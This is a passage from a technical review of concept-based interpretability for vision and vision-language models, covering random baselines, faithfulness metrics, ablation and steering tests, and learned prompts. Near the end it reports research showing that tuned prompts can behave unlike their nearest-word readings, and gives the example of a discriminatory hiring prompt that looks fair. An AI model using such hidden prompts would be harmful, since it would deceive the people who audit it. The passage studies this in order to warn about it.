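| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept detection measures how accurately a classifier can identify a concept using only the single best dictionary entry for it. Editing tests whether changing entries can alter one fact without altering a related one, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that French is spoken there. Descriptions of entries were also nearly as accurate when the directions stayed near their random start (0.88) as when the dictionary was fully trained (0.90).

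The trained dictionaries were significantly better than the random baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons for detection and 20 of 30 for editing, with only three runs each, and no single baseline matched them on everything. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match the trained dictionaries is therefore too strong. The editing score averages whether the target fact changes and whether the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would fail the first part and pass the second, scoring about 0.5, so the 0.55 for random directions is close to no effect.

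The directions kept near their random start aren't very random either. A vector that keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But raising the minimum to 0.95, which limits the reachable cosine to 0.31, only lowered the editing score to 0.68 and the detection score to 0.64. Korznikov and colleagues are therefore right that good scores on these tests are weak evidence for any particular direction.

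Concept detection picks the best of many entries, so it can find a good match by chance. The CLIP dictionary of Lim and colleagues has 49,152 entries for activations of 768 numbers. If the entries were random directions, a typical one would have a cosine of about 0.04 with a given concept, but the best would reach about 0.15. With the group separation used earlier ($D$ = 8, $\sigma$ = 1), the typical direction would detect the concept with 56% accuracy and the best with 73%. A fair control therefore has to search as many random directions as the dictionary has entries.

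Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on synthetic activations whose true directions they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 directions, some of which appeared much more often than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. This is a bad sign for few-shot explanations, because a concept that distinguishes an unusual new class may well be rare in the autoencoder's training data.

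The evidence for CLIP is more limited. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random dictionaries by looking at images that activated rarely active entries. Some trained entries looked clearer in the third and ninth layers, but many in the fifth and seventh were ambiguous.

### Shuffled class labels

Shuffling the class labels before adaptation can test whether an explanation depends on what the model learned from the examples. The classifier will usually still fit its training examples, because a linear layer can fit any labels when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

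After the labels are shuffled, a good method should report the concepts each class now depends on. Suppose adaptation uses the vector of one photo as each class embedding, and shuffling gives the label "zebra" to a photo of a fire engine. The method should then report concepts like "red" and "truck" for the zebra class. If it still reports "stripes", it is getting the concept from the class name. This could easily happen when a language model proposes the concepts for each class.

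Prompt learning complicates the test because the word "zebra" stays in the prompt after shuffling. The class embedding may still encode information about stripes, so "stripes" could be a correct explanation. One would also have to replace the class names with arbitrary words.

With 16 photos per class, shuffling mixes many kinds of objects within each class. If the class embeddings are averages, they all end up near the overall average and differ mainly by chance. Any concept that seems distinctive of a shuffled class reflects the accidental mix of its 16 photos, so its importance is a baseline for the importance of concepts in the real classifier.

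### A different set of concept photos

The last control keeps the concepts meaningful but changes the photos that define them. Since the model stays the same, its explanation shouldn't change much. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this on a network that sorts images into 365 kinds of scene. They took their concepts from two image collections with labelled objects, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

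They first fitted a linear model that predicts the network's output from the concept labels. The most important concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. They also used a method that names individual neurons after the concepts that activate them, and 60 of 123 neurons got very different names from the two collections. One neuron was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

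Some of this may only reflect differences in labels, since a method can't report ice rinks if the collection has no label for them. But Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one on each collection. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, even though the vectors worked well on their own collections, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal.

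Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Noise could also contribute. If the two vectors' errors are independent and each vector has a cosine of about 0.28 with the same true direction, the expected cosine between them is 0.08. Such vectors can still classify well. Training a vector on each half of ADE20k could separate the two explanations. If the cosine between those vectors is much higher than 0.08, the choice of collection matters.

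One recommendation is to use concept photos that resemble the model's training data. This is hard to apply to a few-shot model, which learned first from a huge collection and then from a handful of new photos. Someone could also change an explanation by altering the concept photos, without changing the model's predictions.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. Median precision, adjusted for how common each label is, was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This makes it doubtful that the model recognises the objects first and infers the room from them. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because a whole network was trained on the scenes, while the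 concepts were learned only by a linear classifier on another network's features.

### Testing the measures of faithfulness

Kumar and Ahuja apply negative controls to the measures that researchers use to judge explanations. They study methods that find concepts without labels and give each class $k$ a few concept vectors $v_{k,j}$, each with an importance $\alpha_{k,j}$. To judge whether such an explanation is faithful, one needs a rule for turning it back into the model's output, which they call a surrogate. (They reject tests that delete concepts, partly because it's unclear how to delete one without affecting others.) Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, uses a plain weighted sum:

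$$\hat y_k = \sum_j \alpha_{k,j}\,c_{k,j}(h)$$

Here $h$ is the activation that enters the final layer, and $c_{k,j}(h)$ is the amount of concept $j$ in $h$, which in the simplest case is $h \cdot v_{k,j}$. They chose a sum because the surrogate represents the reasoning a person would need to get from the explanation to the prediction. If the surrogate were complicated, that person could not see how the explanation leads to the prediction.

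SURF compares the result with the model's real output for every class. One version averages the absolute errors in the class scores. The other converts the scores to probabilities and computes

$$\mathrm{SURF}_{\mathrm{EMD}} = \frac{1}{2|V|}\sum_{x \in V}\sum_k |p_k(x) - \hat p_k(x)|$$

over a set of test images $V$. This error is 0 if the probabilities match exactly and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Kumar and Ahuja use both because the first pays little attention to the predicted class when there are many classes, while the second pays little attention to the rest.

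Earlier surrogates reconstruct the activation from its concepts and then pass it to the model's own final layer. The one that came with a method called ICE computes

$$\hat y_k = w_k \cdot \hat h, \qquad \hat h = \sum_j c_{k,j}(h)\,v_{k,j}$$

when the reconstruction is linear. The importances don't appear anywhere, so wrong ones can't hurt the result. The concepts don't need to mean anything either. Any $d$ perpendicular unit vectors in a $d$-dimensional space, even random ones, reconstruct $h$ perfectly, and the model's own weights then produce the right answer. The surrogate of another method, ConceptSHAP, goes further and trains a small neural network with about a million weights to do the reconstruction. That network can make up for bad concepts.

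Kumar and Ahuja checked whether each measure gets worse as the explanation becomes more random. They used ResNet-50, fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of photos in 101 classes. For the perfect explanation, they gave each class a single concept, its own weight vector, with the vector's length as the importance. They then randomised the importances and finally the concepts as well. These are the average probability errors over 10 runs:

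| Explanation | SURF | ICE's surrogate | ConceptSHAP's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

Random importances don't change the result of ICE's surrogate at all, and ConceptSHAP's surrogate gives its best result for random concepts. Only SURF's result gets worse at each step. Another common measure, how often the surrogate and the model pick the same class, also fails to detect random importances. With SURF's surrogate, the two still agreed 97.5% of the time.

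The check favours SURF, since a weighted sum has the same form as the layer it has to reproduce. ConceptSHAP may also have scored the perfect explanation poorly because its network was badly trained. The network only had to multiply each projection by a fixed vector $u$ with $w_k \cdot u = \|w_k\|$ for every class, and about a hundred such conditions are normally easy to satisfy in the 2,048 dimensions of ResNet-50's final layer. Even so, a measure is hard to rely on if its result depends on how well its own network was trained.

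### How real explanations score

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Probability error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
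| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |

The last column shows how well the explanation reproduces the model's ranking of all the classes. Random concepts, with only one per class, had a probability error of 0.883 on this network, so by that measure they explain it about as well as CRAFT or ConceptSHAP and better than CDISCO. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful.

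This is a bit harsh on CRAFT. Its explanations identify the model's top class 90.6% of the time, compared with 1.3% for random concepts. The probability error also depends on the scale of the importances. An explanation whose scores were all exactly half the model's would rank the classes perfectly but produce probabilities that are too even. CRAFT takes its importances from a sensitivity analysis, which isn't designed to produce multipliers for a sum. ICE takes its importances from TCAV, and if these are the usual TCAV scores, each can only be 0 or 1 on a linear final layer.

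Scale isn't the whole problem, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves the rank correlation unchanged, and that was below 0.15 for six of the seven methods. Kumar and Ahuja point out that most of the methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class. The concepts for "zebra" then have to score images of pianos too, even though they weren't fitted to do that. How the model ranked the other classes may not matter to someone who only wants to know why it chose zebra, but it does matter to someone who wants to know why it didn't choose horse.

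The results were also poor elsewhere. The sparse autoencoder had the lowest probability error on two other networks, but that error was still 0.567 on one and 0.226 on the other. On a network that estimates people's ages, the autoencoder's explanations differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average, while the network's estimates differed from the true ages by 5.14. Using more concepts didn't reliably help. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two measures, while MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off.

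Kumar and Ahuja tested networks trained on ordinary training sets rather than a few examples. But SURF works only on a final linear layer, and many few-shot classifiers add such a layer to a frozen encoder, so SURF should carry over to them easily.

### The class embedding as its own explanation

Judging explanations by their output alone is a problem because an explanation can match the model's output exactly and still explain nothing to a person. In Kumar and Ahuja's check, the perfect explanation for a linear layer is the class's own weight vector, which reproduces every score. A person learns from it only that the model calls an image a zebra when its activation points in the zebra direction. Kumar and Ahuja accept that SURF measures only faithfulness and say that a separate test of interpretability should accompany it.

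Random concepts can get a perfect SURF score as well. For any $d$ perpendicular unit vectors $v_j$,

$$\sum_j (w_k \cdot v_j)(h \cdot v_j) = w_k \cdot h$$

so a full set of random directions with the right importances has no error at all. A low error is therefore only impressive if the concepts are few and come from somewhere other than the class weights, such as words or separate photos.

One can then ask how much of the class weights a set of named concepts accounts for. Fit $w_k$ as a sum of the concept vectors plus a remainder $r$, so that $r \cdot h$ is the part of the score that the concepts leave out. If the activations vary equally in all directions, the share of the score's variance that the concepts explain is

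$$1 - \frac{\|r\|^2}{\|w_k\|^2}$$

On average, K random directions in a d-dimensional space would capture K/d of a vector's squared length. In 512 dimensions, that is about 1% for five concepts and 50% for 256, so a long list of concepts can look like a good explanation even if the concepts are arbitrary. For CLIP, random words are a better baseline than random directions because all the text vectors share a component. The accuracy of concept bottlenecks raises a similar issue.

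The zebra class from the earlier example had weights of 0.2 for stripes and 1.0 for grass. Stripes account for 4% of the squared length of that weight vector and grass for 96%. A random direction in the same two-dimensional space would account for 50% on average, so a random concept would usually explain this class better than stripes.

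## Does the prediction change when the concept is changed?

Surrogate Faithfulness compares an explanation with the model's output on unaltered images, which isn't enough when two features always appear together. If every test image has either both stripes and grass or neither, $1.2s$ matches every zebra score, so an explanation that mentions only stripes matches the model perfectly even though the score depends mostly on grass. The claim that the prediction depends on stripes is causal. It means that the score would have been different if the stripes had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. Testing it requires making that change, at least approximately, and running the model again.

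### Three places to make the change

One can change the input, the activations or the weights. Changing the input means editing the photo, for example by painting over the grass. The simplest change to the activations is ablation, which removes the concept by projecting it out. For an activation $a$ and a concept vector $v$ of length one, the edited activation is

$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v$$

The dot product $a \cdot v$ is the amount of the concept in the activation, and the subtraction sets that amount to zero.

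A zebra on grass has the activation (1, 1) and a score of 1.2. Removing stripes, with $v$ = (1, 0), gives (0, 1) and a score of 1.0. Removing grass gives (1, 0) and a score of 0.2. For any linear score $w \cdot a$, the drop is

$$w \cdot a - w \cdot a' = (a \cdot v)(w \cdot v)$$

When the classifier is a linear layer over a frozen encoder, ablating a concept changes the class score by the amount of the concept in the image times the class's sensitivity to it, so ablation adds little to what the sensitivity already shows. Ablation is more informative in earlier layers, where the effect also depends on how the rest of the network responds.

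A drop in the score does not always change the predicted class. If the classifier predicts "horse" whenever the zebra score is below 0.9, removing stripes leaves the prediction at "zebra", while removing grass changes it to "horse". If the threshold were 1.1, removing either one would change the prediction, although grass would still affect the score five times as much as stripes.

Changing the weights can have the same effect as ablation. For example, replacing $w$ with $w - (w \cdot v)v$ also lowers every score by $(a \cdot v)(w \cdot v)$. In earlier layers the effects can differ, because information about the concept may bypass the edited weights through other connections. Kumar and Ahuja describe a weight-changing test from the method CDISCO, which sets the parameters associated with a concept to zero and measures how much accuracy falls.

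### Removing the sea from a photo of a ship

Editing photos and editing activations can give opposite answers. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, testing CLIP and two older image classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG19, on photos of animals and vehicles and on satellite images. Their concept vectors came from CLIP's text encoder. For ResNet18 and VGG19, they mapped each image's embedding into CLIP's space with a linear map, removed a concept there, and mapped the result back with a second linear map.

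Canizales and colleagues first found sets of concepts whose removal from the embedding changed the predicted class, such as "sea" and "freight" for a ship. Then they used an image generator to remove the same things from the photos, mostly leaving a white background, or to replace the sea with dirt or grass. The predicted class stayed the same for 96% of the edited photos, though the paper doesn't report how many photos there were. The embeddings of the edited photos also had positive cosines with the vectors for the removed concepts. The researchers conclude that the encoders may infer concepts from context, so a ship's hull could be enough to produce "sea".

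Alternatively, the "sea" vector may never have stood for water alone. It came from captions, and CLIP learned from web data in which the word "sea" often accompanies ships. A positive cosine also doesn't show how far the amount of "sea" fell after the edit. In either case, the label is misleading, because the class depends on a direction that remains active when the photo contains no sea.

The same thing could happen with the zebra if someone replaced the grass in a photo with sand but the encoder still produced $g$ = 0.8, because zebras usually stand on grass. The score would fall only from 1.2 to 1.0, while removing $g$ from the activation would lower it to 0.2. Both results are correct, because the score depends heavily on $g$ but $g$ depends only slightly on whether this photo contains grass. Editing the photo tests whether the classifier will recognise zebras in a desert, while editing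 the activation tests which internal direction produces the score.

### Which concepts are necessary, and which are enough?

Canizales and colleagues look for two kinds of concept sets. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the predicted class. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the class when every other concept in the vocabulary is removed. For a zebra on grass and a threshold of 0.9, grass alone is both a contrastive and an abductive explanation. With a threshold of 1.1, removing either stripes or grass changes the class, so each is a contrastive explanation, and only the two together form an abductive one.

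The answer can depend heavily on how the concept is removed. Canizales and colleagues compared three methods. Their method, Ortho, makes the smallest change to the embedding that sets the removed concepts to zero and leaves the amounts of all the others unchanged. A second method writes the embedding as a sparse sum of word vectors, as SpLiCE does, and drops the concept's word. The third, LEACE, learns from examples how to transform embeddings so that no linear classifier can detect the concept.

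Whether the prediction changes depends on the method used to remove the concept. For photos that CLIP correctly classified as frogs, removing "reptile" alone changed the class in 99% of cases with SpLiCE and 63% with LEACE. With Ortho, "reptile" was hardly ever necessary to the prediction, and the most common contrastive explanation had six concepts and applied to only 10% of the photos.

Part of the reason is that concept vectors overlap. Let $v_1$ be the concept to remove and $v_2$ another concept, with a cosine of $c$ between them. Projecting out $v_1$ also lowers the amount of $v_2$ by $c\,(a \cdot v_1)$. To prevent this, Ortho uses

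$$a' = a - (a \cdot v_1)\,\frac{v_1 - c\,v_2}{1 - c^2}$$

when these are the only two concepts. If a linear class score is equally sensitive to both, this lowers the score by only $1/(1+c)$ times as much as plain projection would. At a cosine of 0.9, the effect is about half as large, even though the activation moves 2.3 times as far. Ortho is right if "removing reptile" should leave everything that reptiles share with snails. A user who thinks of the shared part as belonging to "reptile" would prefer plain projection.

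Some of the concepts that passed these tests are strange. Removing "tennis" with Ortho changed ResNet18's prediction for every satellite image of annual crops that was analysed, and removing "modest" changed VGG19's prediction in 90% of cases. The tennis vector might respond to flat rectangles, which courts and fields have in common, but it is hard to think of a similar explanation for "modest". Canizales and colleagues suspect that the linear maps between VGG19 and CLIP are poor. Many other edits of the same size might also change these predictions. Moving the embeddings equally far in random directions would test this, but the paper reports no such comparison.

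The sets of concepts that were supposed to be sufficient could also fail when more of the embedding's original content was restored. To keep the search manageable, Canizales and colleagues assumed that restoring a removed concept never changes the prediction away from the original class. They tested this by restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time. Across eight groups of images, the prediction stayed with the original class in 53% to 99% of the checks.

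### Swapping concepts between images

Setting a concept to zero may create an activation that no real image would produce. One way to reduce this risk is to copy the amount of the concept from another image. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, did this with a network that detects deepfakes, which are manipulated images or videos of faces. They learned 16 concept vectors from one of its later layers and wrote each activation as

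$$X = X_{\text{base}} + S^{\top}u$$

The rows of $S$ are the concept vectors, $u$ holds the concept amounts, and $X_{\text{base}}$ is what remains when every concept detector is exactly at its decision threshold. The experiment then combined the base of one image with the concept amounts of another and ran the rest of the network. In 87.3% of cases, the prediction matched the one for the image that supplied the concepts.

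The baseline for the 87.3% is unclear because the paper doesn't say whether the pairs were drawn at random or all had different predictions. About 78% of the test images were fake. If Vanian and colleagues drew the pairs at random and the predictions had the same balance, the two predictions would already match in 66% of pairs, and a swap that did nothing would get that score. In that case, if the swap never changed a prediction that already matched, it must have produced a match in about 63% of the remaining pairs. If all the pairs had different predictions, 87.3% would be much more impressive.

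The swap also replaces all 16 concepts at once. Vanian and colleagues found that about 25 directions captured over 90% of the variance in this layer, so 16 well-chosen directions may carry much of what distinguishes one image from another. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the network uses these directions as a group, but it doesn't test any single direction or its name. For example, the direction called "fake-mouth" overlapped most with the lower lip, but the shared area was only 7% of the combined area. The "fake" in the name came partly from the direction's effect on the prediction, so finding that it pushes predictions toward "fake" doesn't independently confirm the name.

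In a second experiment, they added or removed chosen concepts to correct the detector's mistakes, and succeeded 99.8% of the time. They set the concepts to high or low values taken from real activations, which is safer than setting them to zero. But they chose concepts that the prediction was already very sensitive to, and there were only two classes, so the high success rate is unsurprising. It shows that changing these concepts can reverse a mistake, but not that the concepts caused it.

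### Making a model see a red rose as blue

Steering adds a concept to the activations and checks whether the output changes as the label predicts. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tested it on three models that answer questions about images: Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. To replace colour A with colour B, they changed the vector $h$ of each image patch to

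$$h' = h - (h \cdot v_A)\,v_A + (h \cdot v_A)\,v_B$$

The amount of B added equals the amount of A removed, so there is no need to choose a steering strength. The vectors for six colours came from synthetic images of coloured shapes and were then tested on 60 real photos. Each of the 30 possible colour changes had 10 trials, and a trial succeeded if the model named the new colour.

| How they obtained the vectors | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
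|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Probe restricted to a few shared directions | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Average activation minus the overall average | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The averaged vectors give good evidence that the concept's label is correct and that the model uses the concept. If an edit only erased red and the model then picked at random from the other five colours, it would name the intended one about 20% of the time. The edits succeeded 85% to 96% of the time, which disrupting the activations could not explain. The vectors also worked on photos with shadows and varied shades, although Savietto and colleagues made them using only one shade per colour.

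Savietto and colleagues attribute the failure of the ordinary probes to shortcuts, meaning that the probes found directions that separate the training images but don't match how the model represents colour. This fits the earlier evidence that a probe can read a concept through a direction the model hardly uses. But the probes may also have failed because their edits were too small. Under the formula, if a probe's vector has only a small dot product with the patch vectors, the edit removes little of A and adds little of B. Repeating the test with equally large edits would show how much of the gap comes from the direction itself.

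### Why an intervention can mislead

A noisy concept vector weakens an intervention, which matters a lot when few examples are available. Suppose the estimated vector has a cosine of $c$ with the true one, and its error is unrelated to the activation being edited. Projecting the activation onto the estimated vector captures a fraction $c$ of the concept, and only a fraction $c$ of what is removed lies along the true direction, so ablation removes $c^2$ of the concept. With the earlier numbers for 512 dimensions, ablation removes 6% of the concept with one example per group, 20% with four and 50% with sixteen. If removing "stripes" hardly changes the score, the class may not depend on stripes, or most of the concept may still be in the activation.

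A mislabelled vector can remove too much. The bad stripes vector from the zebra example, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, mixes stripes and grass equally. Removing it from a zebra on grass gives (0, 0), so the score falls from 1.2 to 0 and stripes appear to explain the whole score. Removing it from a zebra on sand, where there was no grass to remove, gives (0.5, −0.5) and a score of −0.4. The −0.5 is a negative amount of grass, which no real image has.

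Removing a concept can push the activation out of its normal range even when the concept's vector is correct. For example, a concept's amount might be 2 in images without it and 5 in images with it. Setting the amount to zero would then put it well below its level in images without the concept, so replacing 5 with 2 would be better. The editing procedure can also change the prediction before any concept is removed. When Canizales and colleagues used SpLiCE to rewrite VGG19's embeddings as sums of word vectors, the prediction often changed even when they kept every word, so they stopped using SpLiCE on that model.

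They also checked whether an edit made in CLIP's space persisted after it was mapped back to the original network. On photos of things with wheels, a separate probe scored "wheels" at 0.92 before the edit and 0.79 after they removed "wheels". When they instead removed the unrelated concept "ears", the "wheels" score was 0.84. Much of the drop may therefore have come from the editing procedure, and most of the "wheels" concept was still readable after it was removed.

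Backup features cause the opposite problem by hiding a real dependence. Suppose a different network scores the zebra class as the larger of $s$ and $g$. For a zebra on grass, removing either stripes or grass alone leaves the score at 1, because the other is still there. Removing both lowers it to 0. CLIP's deer class may be similar. With Ortho, keeping only "hunting" preserved the class for 74% of photos, but the most common contrastive explanation required removing wildlife, hunting, rack and forest together. Since these concepts overlap and Ortho protects the ones it isn't removing, the editing method may have created some of this redundancy.

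### Steering through a direction the model doesn't use

An intervention may also change the output through a direction that doesn't affect the model's normal behaviour. Suppose an activation has two numbers, $p$ and $q$. $p$ is 1 for striped images and 0 for others, but has no effect on the zebra score. $q$ is 0 for every real image, but would raise the score by its own value if it changed. Stripes then have no effect on the score.

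The vector $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ distinguishes striped images from others perfectly. Copying the amount of $v$ from a striped image, (1, 0), into a plain one, (0, 0), produces (0.5, 0.5) and raises the score by 0.5. Removing $v$ from the striped image gives (0.5, −0.5) and lowers its score by 0.5. Both score changes come entirely from $q$, which had never been active before the edits, even though the tests seem to confirm that the model uses stripes.

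Makelov, Lange and Nanda called this problem an interpretability illusion in 2023. The risk is greatest when someone searches for the vector that makes the intervention work best, because directions like $q$ score well in that search. Savietto and colleagues computed their averaged vectors without looking at the effects of steering, so the illusion is less likely in their case but still possible.

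In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that even intuitive explanations can count as illusions under that definition. The original zebra score, $0.2s + 1.0g$, shows why this is a serious objection. The correct stripes vector, (1, 0), is the sum of a part parallel to the class weights, about (0.04, 0.19), and a perpendicular part, about (0.96, −0.19), which doesn't affect the score. Rejecting every vector that has a part with no effect on the score would reject the correct one. A better check is whether real images differ along the part that affects the score, as they do in this example but not in the one with $p$ and $q$.

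### The case against deletion tests

Kumar and Ahuja think deletion tests are too unreliable to judge explanations. Five of the methods they discuss used such tests, but no two deleted concepts and measured the result in the same way. Some painted image regions grey, while others filled them in with plausible content, masked them, or set weights or concept scores to zero. Kumar and Ahuja first object that none of these choices is guaranteed to remove the concept and leave everything else intact. Averaging over realistic replacement values would be more accurate, but it requires a lot of computation.

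Their second objection is that deletion can produce inputs or activations unlike any the model normally receives, and a highly non-linear model may respond to them unpredictably. They cite earlier work that exploited this by altering a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, which hid its dependence on an undesirable feature without removing that dependence on normal inputs.

The results above support much of this. The three removal methods disagreed about "reptile", and the effect of removing "modest" is hard to take at face value. But a defender of interventions can answer that comparing outputs on unaltered images is no substitute, because it can't separate the effects of features that always appear together.

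The second objection is also weaker for a final linear layer, where Kumar and Ahuja tested their own measure. The effect of deleting a concept there is exactly $(a \cdot v)(w \cdot v)$, however unusual the edited activation is. That activation might still correspond to no possible image, but its effect on the layer's output is predictable. Deletion is therefore safer for few-shot classifiers with such a layer on a frozen encoder than for deep networks in general. The objection still holds for edits to pixels or earlier layers. Replacing a concept with values from real images only partly answers it, because two realistic values can still make an unrealistic combination.

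### What an intervention should report

Intervention results should include how much the class score changed as well as how often the predicted class did, because almost any edit will change a prediction with a narrow lead, while one with a wide lead may stay the same even after its most important concept is removed. It also helps to measure how much of the concept remains after removal, using a probe trained on separate examples, because a small effect doesn't show that the concept is unimportant if most of it is still there.

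The change should then be compared with the effect of a random direction. A fair comparison moves the activation equally far, so for a random vector $u$ of length one it uses

$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,u$$

Projecting out a random direction $u$ would be too easy a test, because $u$ usually has a very small dot product with the activation. A fairer test moves the activation along $u$ by $|a \cdot v|$, the size of the concept edit. On a linear layer, this typically changes the class score by about $|a \cdot v|\,\|w\|/\sqrt{d}$. In 512 dimensions, removing a concept vector that has a cosine of 0.2 with the class weights has about 4.5 times that effect. Random directions may still be a weak control if real activations vary mostly along a few other directions, as in the deepfake detector. Equally large edits along unrelated concepts are then a harder test.

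The scores of other classes matter too. If every animal in the training photos stood on grass, removing grass would lower the scores for "zebra" and "horse" alike and might leave the prediction unchanged. Applying an edit that removes stripes to images without stripes should change very little, and a large effect suggests that the edit is damaging something else.

Finally, the test should both remove the concept where it is present and add it where it is absent. If the score is linear, adding and removing the same amount of the concept change it equally in opposite directions. In the network that takes the larger of stripes and grass, removing stripes from a zebra on grass doesn't change the score, but adding them to an image with neither raises it from 0 to 1. A difference like this can reveal a backup feature, here grass, that removal alone would miss.

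Savietto and colleagues came close to this standard in a second experiment, on synthetic images with several coloured shapes. Changing a red square to a blue triangle counted as a success only if the model reported the new object and stopped reporting the old one, with a third object unaffected. The averaged vectors passed in 78% of cases for Qwen and 75% for Gemma, but only 36% for InternVL, which had named the new colour 88% of the time in the simpler test. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the stricter standard may not explain the whole drop.

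## Can a learned prompt be read back in words?

An intervention needs a concept vector that someone has already named. Prompt learning produces unnamed vectors, but it puts them where the model normally receives words, so it's natural to try to translate them back into language. Several methods return words, though it's much less clear that these words describe what the prompt does.

### Vectors in place of words

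CLIP's text encoder receives a prompt as a sequence of vectors. It splits the text into words and parts of words, then looks up each piece in a table of 49,152 vectors with 512 numbers each. Zhou and colleagues, who call their method CoOp, replace everything before the class name with $M$ vectors that training can adjust freely:

$$t_i = [V]_1\,[V]_2 \ldots [V]_M\,[\text{class}_i]$$

The text encoder $g$ turns this sequence into the class embedding $w_i = g(t_i)$. Training backpropagates the error on the labelled images through the frozen text encoder to adjust the vectors $[V]_m$. These vectors don't have to match entries in the table, so they end up between the vectors for actual words. In the version that works better on average, all classes share the same learned vectors and only the class name differs.

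### The nearest word

The oldest way to read such a prompt, from 2021, is to find the word in the model's table nearest to each learned vector. Researchers who tuned prompts for the language model T5 found that the five nearest words were often closely related, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". The words nearest to random vectors weren't related in this way. In one set of questions, about one-fifth were on nature and science, and the prompts trained on that set often lay near "science" and "technology". But the prompts made little sense when read as whole sequences.

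Zhou and colleagues had less success reading prompts learned for CLIP. For a dataset of pet breeds, the words nearest to the 16 learned vectors included "fluffy" and "paw", but also "judge" and "cart". When training started from the words "a photo of a", the nearest words afterwards were mostly still those. Yet average accuracy over 11 datasets was 72.65% whether training started from that phrase or from four random vectors, so the starting point heavily affected the nearest words without changing the average accuracy. Zhou and colleagues warned that a vector's meaning need not match its nearest word.

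### A prompt that reads like something else

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how far the reading and the behaviour can come apart. They tuned prompts for GPT-2, a language model, while pulling each prompt toward a text of their choice. If $p$ is a prompt of $L$ vectors and $E$ holds the table vectors of the chosen text, they minimised

$$\ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\|p - E\|^2}{L}$$

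where $\ell(p)$ is the error on the task and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull. They used 62 texts that had nothing to do with the tasks: 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. For a fair comparison, they also trained prompts of the same length without the pull. These are the averages over all the texts, with $\gamma$ = 0.01:

| Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with the pull | Overlap with the chosen text |
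|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer wanted | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

The last column compares the prompt's nearest words with the chosen text. One prompt sorted news by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews, although its nearest words formed a line of computer code. Pulling the prompts toward correct descriptions of their tasks reduced accuracy by about 1.6% on average, compared with 1.4% for the unrelated texts.

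This works because the lookup maps a whole region of vectors to the same word. A prompt can move around inside these regions, and so change the model's output, without changing its reading. Suppose a task requires some output to change by $\Delta$, and the output's gradient with respect to each of the $L$ prompt vectors has length $q$. If the output is roughly linear over such small moves, the smallest sufficient change moves each vector by

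$$\frac{\Delta}{Lq}$$

With 16 vectors, each needs to move only a quarter as far as with four, so it is more likely to stay near its word. This is consistent with the results on the news task, where four-word prompts kept less than 60% of the chosen text and prompts of 14 words or more kept nearly all of it.

Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for misleading prompts, starting each search at the chosen text. Ordinary training doesn't look for misleading prompts, but it also has to start somewhere, and CoOp's prompts stayed near their starting words too. The few words that did change give a better reason to trust the nearest word. On the five-grade film reviews, a sentence ending in "passive sheep" turned into one ending in "terrible sheep", and accuracy rose from 51.2% to 53.6%. "Terrible" even appeared in the middle of the computer code. A task-related word that wasn't there at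 the start may therefore be a real clue, but we can learn almost nothing from a missing word or one left over from the start.

Khashabi and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this, for example by selling a prompt for ranking job applicants that discriminates against a minority while its nearest words describe a fair procedure.

### Reading the class embedding instead

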